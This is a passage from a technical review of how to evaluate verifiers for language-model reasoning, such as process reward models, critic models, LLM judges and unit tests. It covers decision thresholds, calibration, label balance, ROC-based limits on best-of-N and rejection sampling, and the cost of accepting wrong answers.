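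With the GSM8K threshold, the PRM accepted 82.9 percent of the sound GSM8K solutions but only 31.9 percent of the sound OlympiadBench solutions. Longer solutions explain only part of this gap. Sound solutions average 5.1 steps on GSM8K and 8.7 on OlympiadBench, so the PRM has more chances to reject a correct step on OlympiadBench. But if each correct step passed independently and equally often on both sets, the PRM would still accept about 73 percent of the sound OlympiadBench solutions. It must therefore also give lower scores to correct steps in harder problems.

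F1 understates how much the change would matter to somebody using this PRM to filter solutions. On Omni-MATH, accuracy on sound solutions rose by 16.2 points but F1 rose by only 2.1, because accuracy on flawed solutions, by far the lower of the two, barely changed. A better threshold also doesn't make a weak PRM strong. The PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on human labels scored 50.7 on OlympiadBench, far above the 27.1 that Skywork-PRM-7B reached with its best threshold.

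### Critics have no threshold to adjust

A critic model that returns only a verdict has one TPR and one FPR, which is a single point instead of a curve. Asking the critic several times and taking a vote can move that point. On the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues got these accuracies, in percent, from one greedy answer and from a vote over eight sampled answers:

| Critic model | Flawed, one answer | Flawed, eight votes | Sound, one answer | Sound, eight votes |
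|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 74.9 | 81.6 | 67.4 | 95.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.4 | 62.8 | 98.4 | 96.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7 | 40.6 | 66.3 | 33.2 |

With voting, QwQ-32B-Preview improved on both sound and flawed solutions, and its accuracy on sound ones rose by almost 28 points. Some of the gain may come from sampling, which replaced greedy decoding when voting was introduced. Voting made little difference to Qwen2.5-72B, but it made Qwen2.5-7B reject about twice as many sound solutions.

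The voting rule can also favour acceptance. Suppose the critic reports no error in three of its eight answers and a different faulty step in each of the other five. If the most common answer wins, the critic accepts the solution even though it reported an error in five of the eight answers. This may explain why voting raised Llama-3-70B's accuracy on sound MATH solutions from 72.2 to 93.3 percent but lowered its accuracy on flawed ones from 21.9 to 13.0 percent.

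A researcher who wants a ROC curve for a critic can sample several answers about each solution and use the number that report no error as a score. With eight answers, the critic might accept a solution if at least two report no error, or at least five, or all eight. Each threshold gives a different pair of true positive and false positive rates. Sampling eight answers takes eight times the compute of sampling one.

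### Calibration

A verifier is calibrated if its scores match how often the solutions are correct, so about 80 percent of the solutions it scores at about 0.8 should be correct. A reliability diagram checks this by grouping solutions by score and plotting the share of correct ones in each group. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where a correct solution counts as 1 and an incorrect one as 0. Lower is better. A score of 0.8 adds 0.04 to the average's sum if the solution is correct and 0.64 if it isn't. A verifier that always returns 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25.

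When a verifier's scores are calibrated, a threshold keeps the same meaning from one use to another. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) relies on this to save time. A model works on many solutions to a problem at once, a verifier scores the answers reached so far, and the system stops as soon as one score reaches the threshold. The paper suggests setting the threshold by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the labelled data to test a value chosen on the rest.

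Kim and colleagues' verifier evaluates all the solutions together instead of one at a time. With early stopping, it reached the same accuracy as other verifiers in less than half the waiting time, and it raised best-of-64 accuracy by up to 6 percent. Kim and colleagues attribute both gains to better calibration. That explanation is convincing for early stopping, but less so for best-of-N, where only the order of the scores matters. Evaluating the solutions together probably improved their ranking as well.

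When a system acts on the highest of many scores, that score is more likely than the others to be an overestimate. Kim and colleagues therefore checked calibration separately for the answers that best-of-64 had chosen, and found that it remained good.

A PRM can also estimate how far to trust each of its scores. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, by Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), starts from the noise in Monte Carlo step labels. If a model has a 50 percent chance of finishing a problem from some step, 16 attempts will often produce anywhere from 6 to 10 successes, so the label could be 0.38 or 0.63. An ordinary PRM learns to reproduce that number. Theirs learns two numbers, the chance of success (μ) and a concentration (κ) that is higher when the estimate is more reliable. The uncertainty of a score is then:

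σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

A single threshold on the score would treat two steps that both score 0.8 alike, even if one score is much less certain than the other. If the concentration κ is 4, the standard deviation σ is 0.18, and the true chance of success could easily be 0.6. If κ is 63, σ is only 0.05.

For best-of-16, Li and colleagues averaged the step scores and subtracted a penalty for steps whose σ was above a limit, which is another threshold that someone has to choose. Across four base models, this raised average accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 points over an ordinary PRM. The F1 for judging individual steps changed by only −0.6 to +1.2 points, as expected, because that test applies a threshold to the score alone.

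They also used σ to decide when to stop sampling. The system stops if the leading solution's score, lowered to allow for uncertainty, is still higher than every other solution's score raised for the same reason. Otherwise, it cuts a promising solution at a doubtful step and tries again from there. This used 17 to 34 percent fewer tokens than always sampling 16 solutions, and accuracy rose by 0.7 to 2.0 points. When they estimated the uncertainty from an ordinary PRM's score instead, accuracy was lower in all eight comparisons. However, κ describes how reliable a forecast of success is, not how reliable a judgment that the step is correct would be.

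### Moving a threshold to new tasks and generators

Pooling solutions to different problems can make a verifier look better than it is if it gives high scores to every solution to an easy problem and low scores to every solution to a hard one. Suppose it gives 0.8 to all ten solutions to an easy problem, nine of which are correct, and 0.2 to all ten solutions to a hard problem, one of which is correct. The area under the ROC curve is 0.90 for the pooled solutions but 0.5 within each problem, because the scores there don't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.

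*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found a milder version of this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. A language model estimated the probability that each of an agent's proposed fixes was right. The area was 0.79 with all the fixes pooled and 0.75 within issues. The average score for an issue correlated at 0.59 with how often the agent solved it, so the verifier was partly recognising easy issues. The within-issue figure is the relevant one for a system that has to choose among several fixes for one issue, because recognising that an issue is easy doesn't help it choose.

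With the same verifier, a seemingly reasonable threshold of 0.5 lowered the share of issues the agent solved in one attempt to 25.1 percent, from 32.5 percent without a verifier. The verifier rejected almost a quarter of the correct fixes, and the agent could not try again. Iyengar counted a rejected fix as a failure, so the verifier could only lower the score. It might still be worth using if a wrong fix would do damage. The threshold can be stricter when the agent has more attempts, and Iyengar's method for setting it gave a lenient threshold for two attempts and a stricter one for four or more.

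A threshold can also become unsuitable when the generator changes, and keeping it can make stronger models seem better at getting wrong answers past verifiers. Iyengar used 19 reward models to verify solutions to MATH-500 problems by two versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90 percent of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did so, about as many as expected by chance.

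The reward models had given the larger model's answers higher scores in general, whether right or wrong, so more of both passed the old threshold. They separated its right answers from its wrong ones about as well as they had for the smaller model. This evidence comes from two generators of the same family and one set of problems, and it shows how many verifiers changed in each direction but not by how much. If the pattern holds more widely, a team that switches to a stronger generator can undo much of the rise in false positives by labelling some of the new solutions and resetting the threshold.

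Unit tests have no threshold to adjust, because they return only pass or fail. Iyengar measured how often wrong programs by 17 models passed the original HumanEval tests, using a much larger set of tests to decide which programs were wrong. The rate rose almost in step with the models' ability, from 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B to 31 percent for GPT-4o, both now old. The only way to catch more of these programs is to write more tests.

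## How does the mix of correct and flawed examples change the result?

A verifier's precision depends on the test set's label balance, the proportion of correct to incorrect solutions. Suppose a verifier accepts 90 percent of correct solutions and 10 percent of incorrect ones. On a test set with 500 of each, the verifier accepts 450 correct solutions and 50 incorrect ones, so its precision is 0.9. If only 100 of the 1,000 solutions are correct, the same verifier accepts 90 correct solutions and 90 incorrect ones, and its precision is 0.5.

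### Which scores depend on label balance

Let p be the share of items that are correct. Then:

Accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR)

Precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

F1 on correct items = 2p × TPR / (p + p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

All three formulas contain p. The true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) don't depend on it, because each describes only one class. The same goes for J, which is TPR − FPR, and for balanced accuracy:

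Balanced accuracy = (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2 = (J + 1) / 2

The ProcessBench F1 is also independent of p, since it combines one accuracy for sound solutions with one for flawed solutions. For the verifier above, the scores are:

| Share of items that are correct | Accuracy | Precision | F1 on correct items | Balanced accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
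| 10% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Accuracy stays at 0.90 only because this verifier is equally accurate on correct and flawed items. A more lenient verifier, with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.30, would have an accuracy of 0.925 when 90 percent of items are correct and 0.725 when 10 percent are.

Precision is still useful, but it has to be calculated for the mix of correct and flawed examples the user will face. With the TPR and FPR, the formula above gives the precision for any new mix.

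### Verifiers that accept or reject everything

Most steps in a typical solution are correct, so step-level test sets are often lopsided. If 95 percent of steps are correct, a verifier that accepts everything has an overall accuracy of 0.95 and an F1 of 0.97 on correct steps. Its F1 on wrong steps, its J and its ProcessBench F1 are all 0.

PRMBench's PRMScore averages the ordinary F1 scores for correct and wrong steps. About 16 percent of the steps are wrong, so accepting every step would score about 46, and flipping a coin for each step would score about 43. Math-Shepherd-7B scores 47.0, slightly better than both. Song and colleagues list random guessing at 50.0, which doesn't match their own formula, and describe some models as worse than random.

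Some real verifiers come close to accepting everything. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems, most of them open-ended. The solutions came from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all leading models in 2025. At finding the first error, Llama-3.3-70B had a balanced accuracy of 49.4 percent, about the same as a coin flip, but a ProcessBench F1 of only 2.5. Together, these scores imply that its accuracy was 97.6 percent on one class of solutions, correct or flawed, and 1.3 percent on the other. The 1.3 percent must be for flawed solutions, because Pandit and colleagues found that weak verifiers accept almost everything.

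A verifier that rejects everything can have high precision and recall when flawed items are the positive class. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reports precision and recall on Hard2Verify this way. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions in that benchmark are entirely correct, so a verifier that flagged all 72 would have a precision of 94 percent and a recall of 100 percent.

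An average can also hide programs that give every solution the same verdict. Yin and colleagues examined a batch of GPT-6-astra's pass-or-fail programs for the 222 tasks in VerifierBench. The average TPR was about two thirds, but few individual programs had a TPR near that. Depending on the condition, 68 to 75 of the programs rejected every solution to their task, valid or not, and these programs produced more than 93 percent of all wrongful rejections. The rest wrongly rejected only about 3 percent of valid solutions.

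### Balancing answers does not balance reasoning

Zheng and colleagues put equal numbers of right and wrong final answers in each part of ProcessBench. But the solutions with wrong answers are all flawed, and so are some of those with right answers:

| Part of ProcessBench | Solutions | Flawed | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 400 | 207 | 52% |
| MATH | 1,000 | 594 | 59% |
| OlympiadBench | 1,000 | 661 | 66% |
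| Omni-MATH | 1,000 | 759 | 76% |

A verifier that rejected everything would be correct on 76 percent of the Omni-MATH solutions but only 52 percent of the GSM8K ones, so plain accuracy can't be compared across the four parts. Sun and colleagues built LSR-Ben to balance sound and flawed reasoning, and 49 percent of its solutions are flawed.

The mix of correct and flawed examples also depends on whether each example is a step or a whole solution. In Hard2Verify, more than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps are correct, but 94 percent of its solutions contain an error.

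### When the ranking reverses

Two verifiers can swap places when the balance changes. On OlympiadBench, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4o located the first error in 45.8 percent of flawed solutions and accepted 58.4 percent of sound ones. The PRM that they trained on PRM800K, the human step labels collected by Lightman and colleagues, scored 35.7 and 87.3 percent. Both verifiers date from 2024. Their plain accuracy at different balances would be:

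| Share of solutions that are flawed | GPT-4o (%) | PRM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 55.3 | 74.4 |
| 50% | 52.1 | 61.5 |
| 66% (as in ProcessBench) | 50.1 | 53.2 |
| 74% | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| 90% | 47.1 | 40.9 |

The PRM is ahead until about 74 percent of solutions are flawed, after which GPT-4o is. On Omni-MATH, GPT-4o moves ahead at about 57 percent. Because 76 percent of the Omni-MATH solutions are flawed, GPT-4o has the higher plain accuracy there, 50.1 percent against 43.4 percent. If half were flawed, the PRM would lead by 58.1 percent to 55.4 percent.

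Scores that don't depend on the mix of correct and flawed examples can still rank verifiers differently. On OlympiadBench, the PRM has the higher balanced accuracy, 61.5 against 52.1, but GPT-4o has the higher ProcessBench F1, 51.4 against 50.7. F1 is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on correct and flawed examples, so it penalises the PRM for the gap between the two. Choosing either score means deciding how to weigh the two kinds of error.

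Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for balanced accuracy when a judge is used to compare models. Suppose one model is right 60 percent of the time and another 50 percent. A judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 accepts 58 percent of the first model's answers and 50 percent of the second's, so the true gap of 10 points is measured as 8. In general, the measured gap is the true gap times J (TPR minus FPR), so a higher J makes a real difference between models easier to see.

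In an example from safety testing at Meta, 8.3 percent of responses broke the rules. Judge A caught 76 percent of violations and cleared 85 percent of acceptable responses, while judge B caught 57 percent and cleared 92 percent. Judge B scores higher on accuracy and both kinds of F1, but judge A has the higher J, 0.61 against 0.49. Judge A would also have had the higher accuracy if more than about 27 percent of the responses had been violations.

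Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing the judge with the highest balanced accuracy yielded the one that ranked models best 75.2 percent of the time. The figure was 70.7 percent for the average of two F1 scores, which is how PRMBench scores verifiers, 67.5 percent for accuracy and 61.7 percent for ordinary F1. Balanced accuracy's advantage is unsurprising, since J determines how well a judge preserves gaps between models. The simulated judges had random error rates between 0 and 1, so many were worse than guessing, unlike the judges a team would normally consider.

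Like the ProcessBench F1, balanced accuracy doesn't show which error a verifier tends to make. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 76.6 percent for Qwen3.5-35B, the lowest of the models compared, and 87.7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the highest. The smaller open models were much more likely to accept flawed proofs, a bigger difference than the 11-point gap suggests.

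### Different kinds of flawed solution

Changing the balance of correct and flawed examples leaves the TPR and FPR unchanged only if each class keeps the same mix of items. Verifier A from the running example accepts 80 percent of flawed solutions with right answers and 10 percent of those with wrong answers. Right answers make up about 3 percent of the flawed solutions in the GSM8K part of ProcessBench and 34 percent in the Omni-MATH part. A's FPR against reasoning would therefore be 12 percent on GSM8K and 34 percent on Omni-MATH, even if it accepted each kind of solution at the same rate on both.

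The type of mistake matters too. Sun and colleagues report how often verifiers missed the first error in LSR-Ben, or flagged only a later step, for each type of error:

| Verifier | False outside knowledge (%) | Contradicts the problem (%) | Miscalculation (%) | Faulty logic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15.5 | 10.8 | 43.2 | 16.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.9 | 23.5 | 18.9 | 28.1 |

In biology, 44 percent of the flawed solutions go wrong through false knowledge and 5 percent through a miscalculation. In chemistry, the figures are 13 and 47 percent. If each verifier missed each type of error at the same rate in every subject, GPT-5.5 would miss fewer first errors than DeepSeek-V3.2 in biology (about 17 percent versus about 32) but more in chemistry (about 28 percent versus about 24). This reversal would occur even though both comparisons include only flawed solutions.

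When researchers plant errors, they choose how common each kind is. PRMBench has about 750 solutions for each of eight kinds of planted mistake, and nothing suggests that models make these mistakes equally often. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores 78.6 on false claims stated with confidence but 50.4 on redundant steps, so its overall score depends on how many of each the benchmark includes.

Planted errors may also be easier or harder to notice than natural ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2.0 percent of artificially corrupted solutions. The planted errors may have been easy to spot, but the model was also strict, rejecting 39.2 percent of correct solutions. Separating these explanations would require testing the same verifier on planted and natural errors in otherwise similar solutions.

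An average error rate can also hide a group of errors that a verifier almost never catches. Suppose two verifiers each have an FPR of 20 percent. The first has a 20 percent chance of accepting any incorrect solution each time it checks. The second always accepts the same fifth of incorrect solutions and always rejects the rest. If a solution must pass three checks by the same verifier, the first lets through 0.8 percent of incorrect solutions and the second still lets through 20 percent. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) uses a model of this kind to argue that researchers should measure false acceptances on the generator's own mistakes, because those may be the ones the verifier overlooks.

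### Harder problems and stronger generators

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems from 12 benchmarks and judge one another's solutions, counting a solution as correct if its final answer was correct. Verifiers accepted a larger share of correct solutions (the TPR) on easy problems than on hard ones, but the share of incorrect solutions they rejected showed no clear trend with difficulty. The TPR may fall on hard problems because verifiers often try to solve the problem themselves, and when they get it wrong, they reject the correct solution.

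Gupta and Joshi report, from the same work, that the verifier wrongly rejected 49.0 percent of correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 percent of those to the easiest quarter. If 80 percent of a test set's correct solutions came from the easiest quarter and 20 percent from the hardest, the verifier's true positive rate (TPR) would be 0.90. With the proportions swapped, it would be 0.61. Without balancing, most correct solutions would come from easy problems, so Zhou and colleagues took four correct and four incorrect solutions per problem where they could.

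Stronger generators mainly raised the FPR. According to Gupta and Joshi, the verifier's FPR rose from 0.32 with weak generators to 0.83 with strong ones. Zhou and colleagues found that the TPR rose only slightly, so the verifiers became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. In Iyengar's experiment, by contrast, resetting the threshold removed most of the apparent effect of a stronger generator. The two experiments used different kinds of verifier, and most of the models in both are now old.

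Hard2Verify supports part of this pattern with stronger models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all found errors most easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest generator of the three. But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were worst at finding errors in Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions, even though GPT-5 wrote more fully correct solutions. A generator's overall ability therefore doesn't fully determine how hard its errors are to catch.

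Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's F1 for finding the first error falls from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Label balance can't explain the drop, because F1 doesn't depend on it. Hard2Verify has harder, more open-ended problems and stronger generators, and its annotators gave no credit for insufficiently justified steps. Pandit and colleagues changed all of these together, so the result doesn't show how much each one matters.

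A mixture of generators can also let a verifier score well without checking the mathematics. In the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, two models with 1.5 billion parameters wrote 69 of the 207 flawed solutions but only 14 of the 193 error-free ones. A verifier that recognised their style and rejected everything they wrote would have a J of 0.26. It would fail to locate the errors, which is another reason to require verifiers to identify the exact step. Reporting results separately for each generator would expose this shortcut.

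### Wrong labels

Random labelling mistakes make even the TPR and FPR depend on label balance. Suppose a test set has 1,900 correct steps and 100 wrong ones, and annotators mislabel 5 percent of each. The steps labelled wrong then include 95 correct steps and 95 wrong ones. A perfect verifier accepts the 95 correct ones, so its measured FPR is 50 percent. With 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong steps and the same rate of mislabelling, its measured FPR would be 5 percent.

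Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20 percent of the labels in PRM800K are wrong. PRMBench plants errors in supposedly correct solutions from PRM800K, so some of these solutions may also contain natural errors. A verifier that catches a natural error would lose points. Song and colleagues filtered out low-quality solutions, which should have removed some of these cases.

Mistakes that annotators and verifiers share instead make a weak verifier look better. Suppose a set has 100 sound and 100 flawed solutions, and the annotators overlook the errors in 10 of the flawed ones. A perfect verifier rejects those 10, so its measured TPR is 100/110, or 91 percent. A verifier that misses only the errors in those 10 has a measured TPR of 100 percent. Both have a measured FPR of 0, so the worse verifier appears perfect. Shared mistakes are most likely with subtle errors and with verifiers trained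 on labels by similar annotators.

### Discarded cases

Discarding disputed solutions, as Zheng and colleagues did with about 30 percent of theirs, reduces labelling mistakes but may leave an easier test. Suppose 30 percent of the flawed solutions are discarded, and a verifier finds the first error in 60 percent of those that remain but would find it in only 20 percent of those discarded. Its accuracy on all the flawed solutions would be 48 percent. If its accuracy on the discarded solutions were unknown, the overall figure could be anywhere from 42 to 72 percent.

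Annotators disagreed more often about flawed solutions, so these were probably more likely to be dropped from ProcessBench. If so, the benchmark overstates accuracy more on flawed solutions than on sound ones, and understates how many of the original solutions were flawed.

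## What does each kind of error cost when a verifier picks among candidate answers?

Suppose a generator solves a problem 30 percent of the time, and a verifier accepts 90 percent of the generator's correct solutions and 10 percent of its incorrect ones. The system samples N solutions and submits one at random from those the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts none, the system submits nothing, which counts as a failure.

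Let p be the generator's accuracy, a the probability that a sample is correct and the verifier accepts it, and s the probability that the verifier accepts a sample at all:

a = p × TPR = 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27

s = a + (1 − p) × FPR = 0.27 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

If the samples are independent, the verifier accepts at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. The submitted solution is then correct with probability a/s, which is the verifier's precision on this problem. So:

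Success = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Iyengar proves this formula and extends it to samples from several generators. As N grows, the success rate approaches a/s, which is 79 percent here. More samples can't raise it above that, even though the chance that at least one is correct approaches 100 percent.

The next table shows the success rate, in percent, for this verifier and for two improved versions of it:

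| Verifier | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.0 | 44.8 | 64.3 | 76.6 | 79.4 |
| Half the false negatives (TPR 0.95) | 28.5 | 46.9 | 66.4 | 77.9 | 80.3 |
| Half the false positives (FPR 0.05) | 27.0 | 45.8 | 67.9 | 83.7 | 88.5 |

Halving the false negatives helps more with one or two samples, because the system may not get another chance at a correct solution. With four or more samples, halving the false positives helps more. It also raises the accuracy ceiling by 9 points, compared with 1 point for halving the false negatives.

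The ceiling depends on the two error rates only through their ratio:

Ceiling = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)/p × FPR/TPR)

Halving the FPR halves the ratio of FPR to TPR, while raising the TPR from 0.90 to 0.95 lowers it by only about 5 percent. A much stricter verifier, with a TPR of 0.45 and an FPR of 0.05, would have the same ceiling as the original. It would reject more than half of the correct solutions, but the only effect would be extra sampling, about six samples per acceptance instead of three. If a verifier never accepts a wrong solution, the ceiling is 100 percent for any TPR above zero.

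More sampling doesn't help if the verifier rejects every correct solution to a problem. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) thought it unclear whether this happens in practice. But it does happen when models write the tests, as GPT-6-astra's programs in VerifierBench showed.

The formula applies to one problem at a time, so using average accuracy for p can be misleading. Suppose half of the problems have a p of 0.9 and half a p of 0.1. With the original verifier, the ceilings are 99 and 50 percent, for an average of 74 percent. Using the average p of 0.5 would give 90 percent. Real problems vary this much. Iyengar notes that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average MATH problem 27 percent of the time, so ten attempts would solve 96 percent of problems if all were equally hard. The actual figure is 61 percent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

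### What decides the result with many samples

When a verifier returns scores, the system can use rejection sampling, drawing solutions one at a time and submitting the first whose score reaches a threshold. With no limit on tries, the system's accuracy equals the verifier's precision at that threshold, and it needs 1/s samples on average, where s is the probability that a solution reaches the threshold. A stricter threshold takes more samples and usually gives higher precision. Best-of-N has no threshold, but increasing N has a similar effect because the winning score tends to be higher.

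Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that the two methods approach the same accuracy as the number of samples grows. The limit depends only on p and on the slope, m, of the ROC curve where the false positive rate is close to zero:

Limit = m × p / (m × p + 1 − p)

With p at 0.3, the limit is 79 percent for a slope of 9 and 96 percent for a slope of 50. If some correct solutions score higher than any incorrect solution, the limit is 100 percent. The rest of the curve doesn't affect the limit, because with enough samples the verifier picks only solutions with the highest scores.

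Two verifiers can therefore look the same in most tests and perform very differently with many samples. Suppose verifiers E and F return only accept or reject. E has a TPR of 0.65 and an FPR of 0.05, and F has a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.35. The system picks at random among the solutions the verifier accepts, or among all of them if it accepts none. With p at 0.3, best-of-N accuracy in percent is:

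| Verifier | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 30.0 | 42.6 | 59.8 | 76.0 | 84.8 |
| F | 30.0 | 42.6 | 51.3 | 53.7 | 53.8 |

Both verifiers have a J of 0.6 and an area under the ROC curve of 0.8, and both would be 80 percent accurate on a test set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. If 70 percent of the test solutions were correct, F would have the higher accuracy, 86 percent against 74. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because it gives both errors the same weight, even though drawing another sample can make up for a false negative, while false positives limit performance however many samples are drawn.

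Youden's index, J, has the same weakness, although it does appear in the theory. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, analyse a system that samples until the verifier accepts something. When nothing else restricts the system's choice, its accuracy falls short of 100 percent by:

Shortfall = (1 − p) × (1 − J × p/s)

For a given s, the shortfall shrinks linearly as J rises, but s also depends on the verifier. E and F have the same J, yet their shortfalls are 15 and 46 points because s is 0.23 for E and 0.53 for F.

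E and F also show why results with few samples don't predict results with many. Best-of-2 accuracy depends only on p and the area under the ROC curve, while the limit as N grows depends on one end of the curve. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for any best-of-N results up to a given N, a verifier whose best-of-N accuracy approaches 0 could produce results arbitrarily close to them, and so could one whose accuracy approaches 100 percent. If the ROC curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right, more samples can't reduce accuracy, but small-N results still can't rule out a limit of 100 percent.

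Dorner and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments. Qwen3-1.7B wrote solutions to GSM8K problems, and Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B scored them from 0 to 10. The two verifiers gave the same accuracy when the system drew few samples, but clearly different accuracy when it drew more. For individual questions, they estimated each verifier's ROC curve from 1,000 solutions, and the curves closely predicted the accuracy of both methods.

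Before the limit, rejection sampling does at least as well as best-of-N for the same average number of samples if the ROC curve is concave. With a perfect verifier and a 30 percent chance that each sample is correct, it reaches 100 percent accuracy with 3.3 samples on average, while best-of-4 reaches only 76 percent. Rejection sampling saves samples on easy problems because it stops as soon as it finds an acceptable solution. In Iyengar's simulations on programming problems, stopping at the first acceptance used 5 to 25 percent less of the budget and succeeded about as often. However, the number of samples is hard to control, and drawing them one at a time is slow.

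If the ROC curve isn't concave, best-of-N can get worse as N grows. This happens when a few wrong solutions get the highest scores, because a larger N is more likely to include one of them. A verifier's highest scores can also be more reliable on one subject than on another. Iyengar tested a score that combines many weaker verifiers. Submitting the solution with the highest combined score gave 86 to 93 percent accuracy on MATH-500, compared with about 81 percent for language-model judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it gave about 43 percent, compared with 46 to 49 percent for a single judge.

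### When a wrong answer is worse than none

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that false positives limit repeated sampling. It used the original tests of two programming benchmarks as the verifier and larger test sets, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, to check whether a program was really correct. Iyengar later reused this design. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval+ task and 50 per MBPP+ task.

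Weaker models' programs were more often wrong even when they passed the original tests. For some models, passing programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's single attempts. Those models could not match GPT-4o by sampling until a program passed, however many samples they drew. The same is true of any two models with this gap.

This is consistent with Iyengar's finding, described earlier, that tests wrongly accept a larger share of the stronger models' incorrect programs. Iyengar presents that finding as a replication, but the two rates have different denominators. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, and Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass. Suppose a weak model writes 200 correct programs out of 1,000, and 5 percent of its wrong ones pass. Then 40 of its 240 passing programs are wrong, or 17 percent. If a strong model writes 900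 correct programs out of 1,000 and 30 percent of its wrong ones pass, only 30 of its 930 passing programs are wrong, or 3 percent. The strong model's rate is lower because it writes far fewer wrong programs, even though the tests miss a larger share of them.

So far, a wrong submission has counted the same as no submission. In practice, it can be much worse, for example if the submitted program has a security hole. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right one does good, submitting is worthwhile only when precision is above c/(1 + c). When c is 4, the threshold is 80 percent. The original verifier in the example has a precision of 79.4 percent, so the system would do better to submit nothing. With half the false positives, each submission would be worth 0.43 of a correct answer on average.

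Stroebl and colleagues measured how the penalty for accepting a wrong program affects the best limit on attempts on HumanEval+. They gave 1 point for a correct program, 0 if no program passed, and a penalty of 0 to 8 points for a wrong program that passed. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even though the scoring ignored computation. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero.

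More attempts can hurt because a model usually solves easy tasks at once, so the tasks that remain after several rejections are mostly hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model fitted to Llama 3.1 8B. It solves 87 percent of attempts at easy tasks, which make up 58 percent of the set, and 13 percent of attempts at hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. If the tests have rejected all earlier attempts, the chances for the next one are:

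| Attempt | Task is hard (%) | Correct program passes (%) | Wrong program passes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 56 | 11 |
| 2 | 83 | 26 | 19 |
| 3 | 97 | 15 | 21 |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, a second attempt is still worth making but a third isn't. If the harm is four times as great, only the first attempt is worth making.

The best number of attempts varied a lot between models. For Code Llama and Cohere's Command models, the share of wrong programs rose more slowly with extra attempts, so the best limit was higher, especially when the penalty was small. Stroebl and colleagues don't estimate how much harm a wrong program does in practice. Their verifier has no false negatives, because they dropped the tasks where a program passed the larger set of tests but failed the original ones. The results therefore don't measure how the two errors compare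 when a verifier makes both.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in mathematics. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, they grouped problems by how many samples it took for a verifier to accept one solution and reject another. Human experts checked some of the accepted solutions and judged 28 percent wrong for problems that took two samples, 35 percent for those that took three or four, and 49 percent for those that took five to eight. A language model that checked the accepted solutions found the same trend but greatly underestimated the shares, putting them at 7, 10 and 13 percent.

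### Asking more judges

Taking a majority vote among several judges, or among repeated runs of the same judge, can reduce errors. If each judge is right more often than not and their mistakes are independent, adding judges makes the vote more reliable. But language models often make the same mistakes, so adding judges may help less.

According to Iyengar, more votes lower the precision ceiling exactly when voting increases the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. Suppose that 60 percent of wrong answers each have a 75 percent chance of being accepted by a judge, and the rest each have a 5 percent chance. A single vote accepts 47 percent of the wrong answers, and a majority of very many votes accepts 60 percent. Suppose also that judges always accept 90 percent of the correct answers and never accept the other 10 percent, so voting doesn't change the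 TPR. If 40 percent of the answers are correct, the ceiling falls from 56 to 50 percent.

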